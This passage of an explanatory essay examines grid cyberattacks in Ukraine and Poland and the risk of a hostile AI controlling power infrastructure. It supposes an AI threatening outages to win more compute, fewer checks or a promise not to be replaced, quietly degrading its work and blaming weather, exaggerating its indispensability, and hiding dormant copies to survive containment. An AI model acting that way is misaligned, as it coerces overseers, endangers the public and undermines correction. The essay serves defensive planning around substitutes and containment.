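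A second attack, in December 2016, cut power from a substation of the national grid company. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes (Slowik, 2018). Slowik's employer, the security company Dragos, later concluded that the attackers probably meant the outage as a first step, after which they would disable protective equipment so that physical damage could follow. That attempt failed, but it is a reason not to treat a quick recovery as proof that the danger was small.

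### The December 2025 attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found that grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, though the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program the hackers had planted to destroy data.

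They also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They stopped the plant's steam turbine and its water treatment, and locked staff out of the equipment with new passwords. Staff reset the equipment and reloaded its programs from backups. The plant had a brief outage, but no customers lost heat or electricity.

| Target | Customers who lost service | How long | What kept working |
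|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, three distribution companies, 2015 | About 225,000 | Up to six hours | Breakers operated by hand |
| Ukraine, one substation, 2016 | Those in its service area | Restoration began in 30 minutes | Manual operation |
| Poland, 30 or more wind and solar farms, 2025 | None | Not applicable | Electricity generation |
| Poland, large heat plant, 2025 | None | Not applicable | Security software that blocked the attack |
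| Poland, smaller heat plant, 2025 | None | Brief outage inside the plant | Supply to customers, and backup copies of the control programs |

A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska says the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, so the mild outcome was partly due to luck or the attackers' choice. They also damaged protection equipment in two cases, which shows that a relay's independence depends on what it is connected to.

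Shared dependencies helped the attackers. CERT Polska says companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. The attackers reached the smaller heat plant through an unrelated wind farm that used the same private mobile network. Many companies treat such networks as safe. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the configuration that let one customer's devices contact another's was common in Poland and is probably common elsewhere.

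Staff at the smaller plant also mistook the attack for an accident. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the company assumed one of them had made an error. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Industrial companies often make the opposite mistake and blame a cyberattack for an ordinary fault, which is why the SANS team at first privately doubted that hackers had caused the 2015 outage. Operators who suspect an AI may therefore have to remove it long before they know whether it is hostile or just broken.

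### What a week-long blackout would require

All these attacks were tiny compared with the disasters that people fear from a hostile AI. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. It puts this at four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. The 2015 attack caused at most 225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours of outage, and the GovAI scenario would cause 100 million × 168 = 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

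In GovAI's analysis, attackers could either physically damage critical equipment or trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI finds no single technical step that would stop them. The main obstacle is organizational, since they would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Governments with the best hackers may already be able to do this, but outside a war they have good reason to fear retaliation. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks considerably easier.

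Other researchers expect smaller attacks. In a scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one of the world's most capable hacking organizations cuts power to about a million US customers but holds back enough to avoid certain retaliation. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares past blackouts and judges that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to cut power to tens of millions of people.

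These estimates are about attackers who start outside the control room. An AI that already ran the controls would not need to break in, and it would know each site from daily work. If one model ran hundreds of sites, coordinating an attack across them would be far easier, which would remove much of the obstacle GovAI considers most important. An AI controller is an insider at every site it runs, and Brian Harrell, then a senior US infrastructure official, warned in a National Academies publication that an insider with "the keys to the kingdom" could do devastating harm.

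Threats of retaliation would also work differently against an AI. Economic sanctions wouldn't deter it, but the threat of losing its power supply might. If the AI didn't care about its survival, retaliation wouldn't deter it at all.

A hostile AI would still have difficulty keeping the power off for a week. Once staff had cut its connections, it could no longer reopen a breaker that an engineer had closed. It would have to damage equipment beforehand, retain a hidden connection or rely on people being unable to restore the grid by hand. The first two depend largely on whether relays and separate networks can prevent them, and the third on staffing.

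Suppose crews have to visit 5,000 substations after a blackout, and each visit takes one crew two hours, including travel. Working around the clock, 500 crews would finish in 20 hours, while 50 crews would need 200 hours, or more than eight days. Crews also have to reconnect plants and customers in the right order, which adds time. If a utility had let most of its field staff go because the AI operated everything remotely, a blackout that would have lasted a day could last a week, even if the AI did nothing more.

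### Bargaining by withdrawing service

An AI might also use its position without attacking anything. It could stop dispatching power plants, or threaten to, unless people gave it more computing power, fewer checks or a promise not to replace it. This would reverse the leverage argument, in which people hold this kind of power over AI. The AI might also let its work get gradually worse and blame the weather.

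A hostile AI's threat to shut down infrastructure is stronger the more people would lose by refusing its demand. Suppose a region loses $500 million for each day without power and needs 20 days to install a new controller. With no substitute in the meantime, refusing could cost $10 billion.

Now suppose the region has a substitute that takes two days to start and then supplies 80% of demand. Staff cut the least valuable uses first, so the missing 20% costs only $50 million a day. Refusing would cost 2 × $500 million + 18 × $50 million = $1.9 billion, so the substitute removes 81% of the AI's leverage. More than half of the remaining cost comes from the first two days. If the substitute started after half a day instead, refusing would cost about $1.2 billion.

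A partial substitute would also let people decide who got the remaining power. They could supply hospitals and water pumps but not the data centres that the AI runs on. If the AI then carried out its threat, it might lose more than the region would.

Testing the substitute in advance, for example by running the grid without AI for a day, also gives operators their own estimate of how badly they would manage without the AI. Otherwise they might have only the AI's estimate, and an AI that wanted to stay in place would have a reason to exaggerate.

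Giving in to even a small first demand would make the next one harder to refuse, because the AI would still be in control and staff would have had another year to lose their skills. A region that had to give in once would do best to use the time it gained to build the substitute.

None of this protects against an AI that threatens to destroy equipment. A substitute that can meet 80% of demand with working transformers might meet very little without them. Relays that the AI can't alter are therefore as important in bargaining as in an attack.

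### Neutralizing the threat before reconnecting

Engineers can repair a faulty controller and switch it back on, unlike a hostile one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss includes people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to manage without it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. Against an adversary, he recommends measures that escalate if necessary and stay in force until people have verified that the danger is over.

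The first stage of removing a hostile AI is containment, or cutting it off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The second is neutralization, or making sure it can't resume its activity. Gruetzemacher argues that neutralization has to come before anyone relaxes containment, because otherwise the AI could become active again. It might, for example, have left dormant copies of itself on other devices that could restart when the networks came back.

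The smaller Polish plant shows why this order is hard to follow. Staff began restoring the equipment at about 7:30, but the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. The quick response kept the outage short, but the attackers might have undone the repairs. Resetting the equipment also erased records that investigators needed. It would be safer to disconnect the equipment from every network, save its records, restore it from offline copies, run it locally and reconnect it last. That is practical only if the plant can operate without the network for a while.

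The infrastructure might have to run without AI for weeks. If a hostile AI could have altered 10,000 devices, and 100 technicians could each check five a day, the work would take 20 days, far longer than the proposed 72-hour test. Gruetzemacher points out that the surest method is to leave some containment in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment, but he doubts that people would do this after anything less than a near-existential disaster.

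The most severe form of containment in Gruetzemacher's framework is shutting down the power supply, which could harm billions of people. If the grid has an independent substitute for the AI, officials can instead disconnect the AI's data centres and networks while the power stays on for everyone else. Gruetzemacher suggests taking drastic measures only when the damage from the AI is on the same scale as the damage the measures would do. In the bargaining example, the substitute lowers that threshold from $10 billion to $1.9 billion, so officials could act much earlier. He adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it knew that people could bear the damage of shutting it down.

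Nobody has tested this framework in a real incident, and it doesn't explain how people would detect a hostile AI. Its rule about neutralization is still persuasive, because it requires only that the AI could come back.

Software can't finish the recovery if equipment is broken. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) stresses that after physical damage, repair crews must reach substations quickly to make them safe, assess the damage and begin restoring power. A hostile AI without capable robots would also need such crews to keep its own electricity, so their refusal to work for it would be one of the strongest forms of leverage people had left.

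The crews, in turn, need fuel, spare parts and a truck that can carry a transformer. If the same AI also ran the region's freight, a utility that could otherwise operate the grid by hand might be left waiting for a part that nobody could find in the warehouse. Utilities can avoid some of these delays by keeping important spares near the substations and a paper list of where they are.
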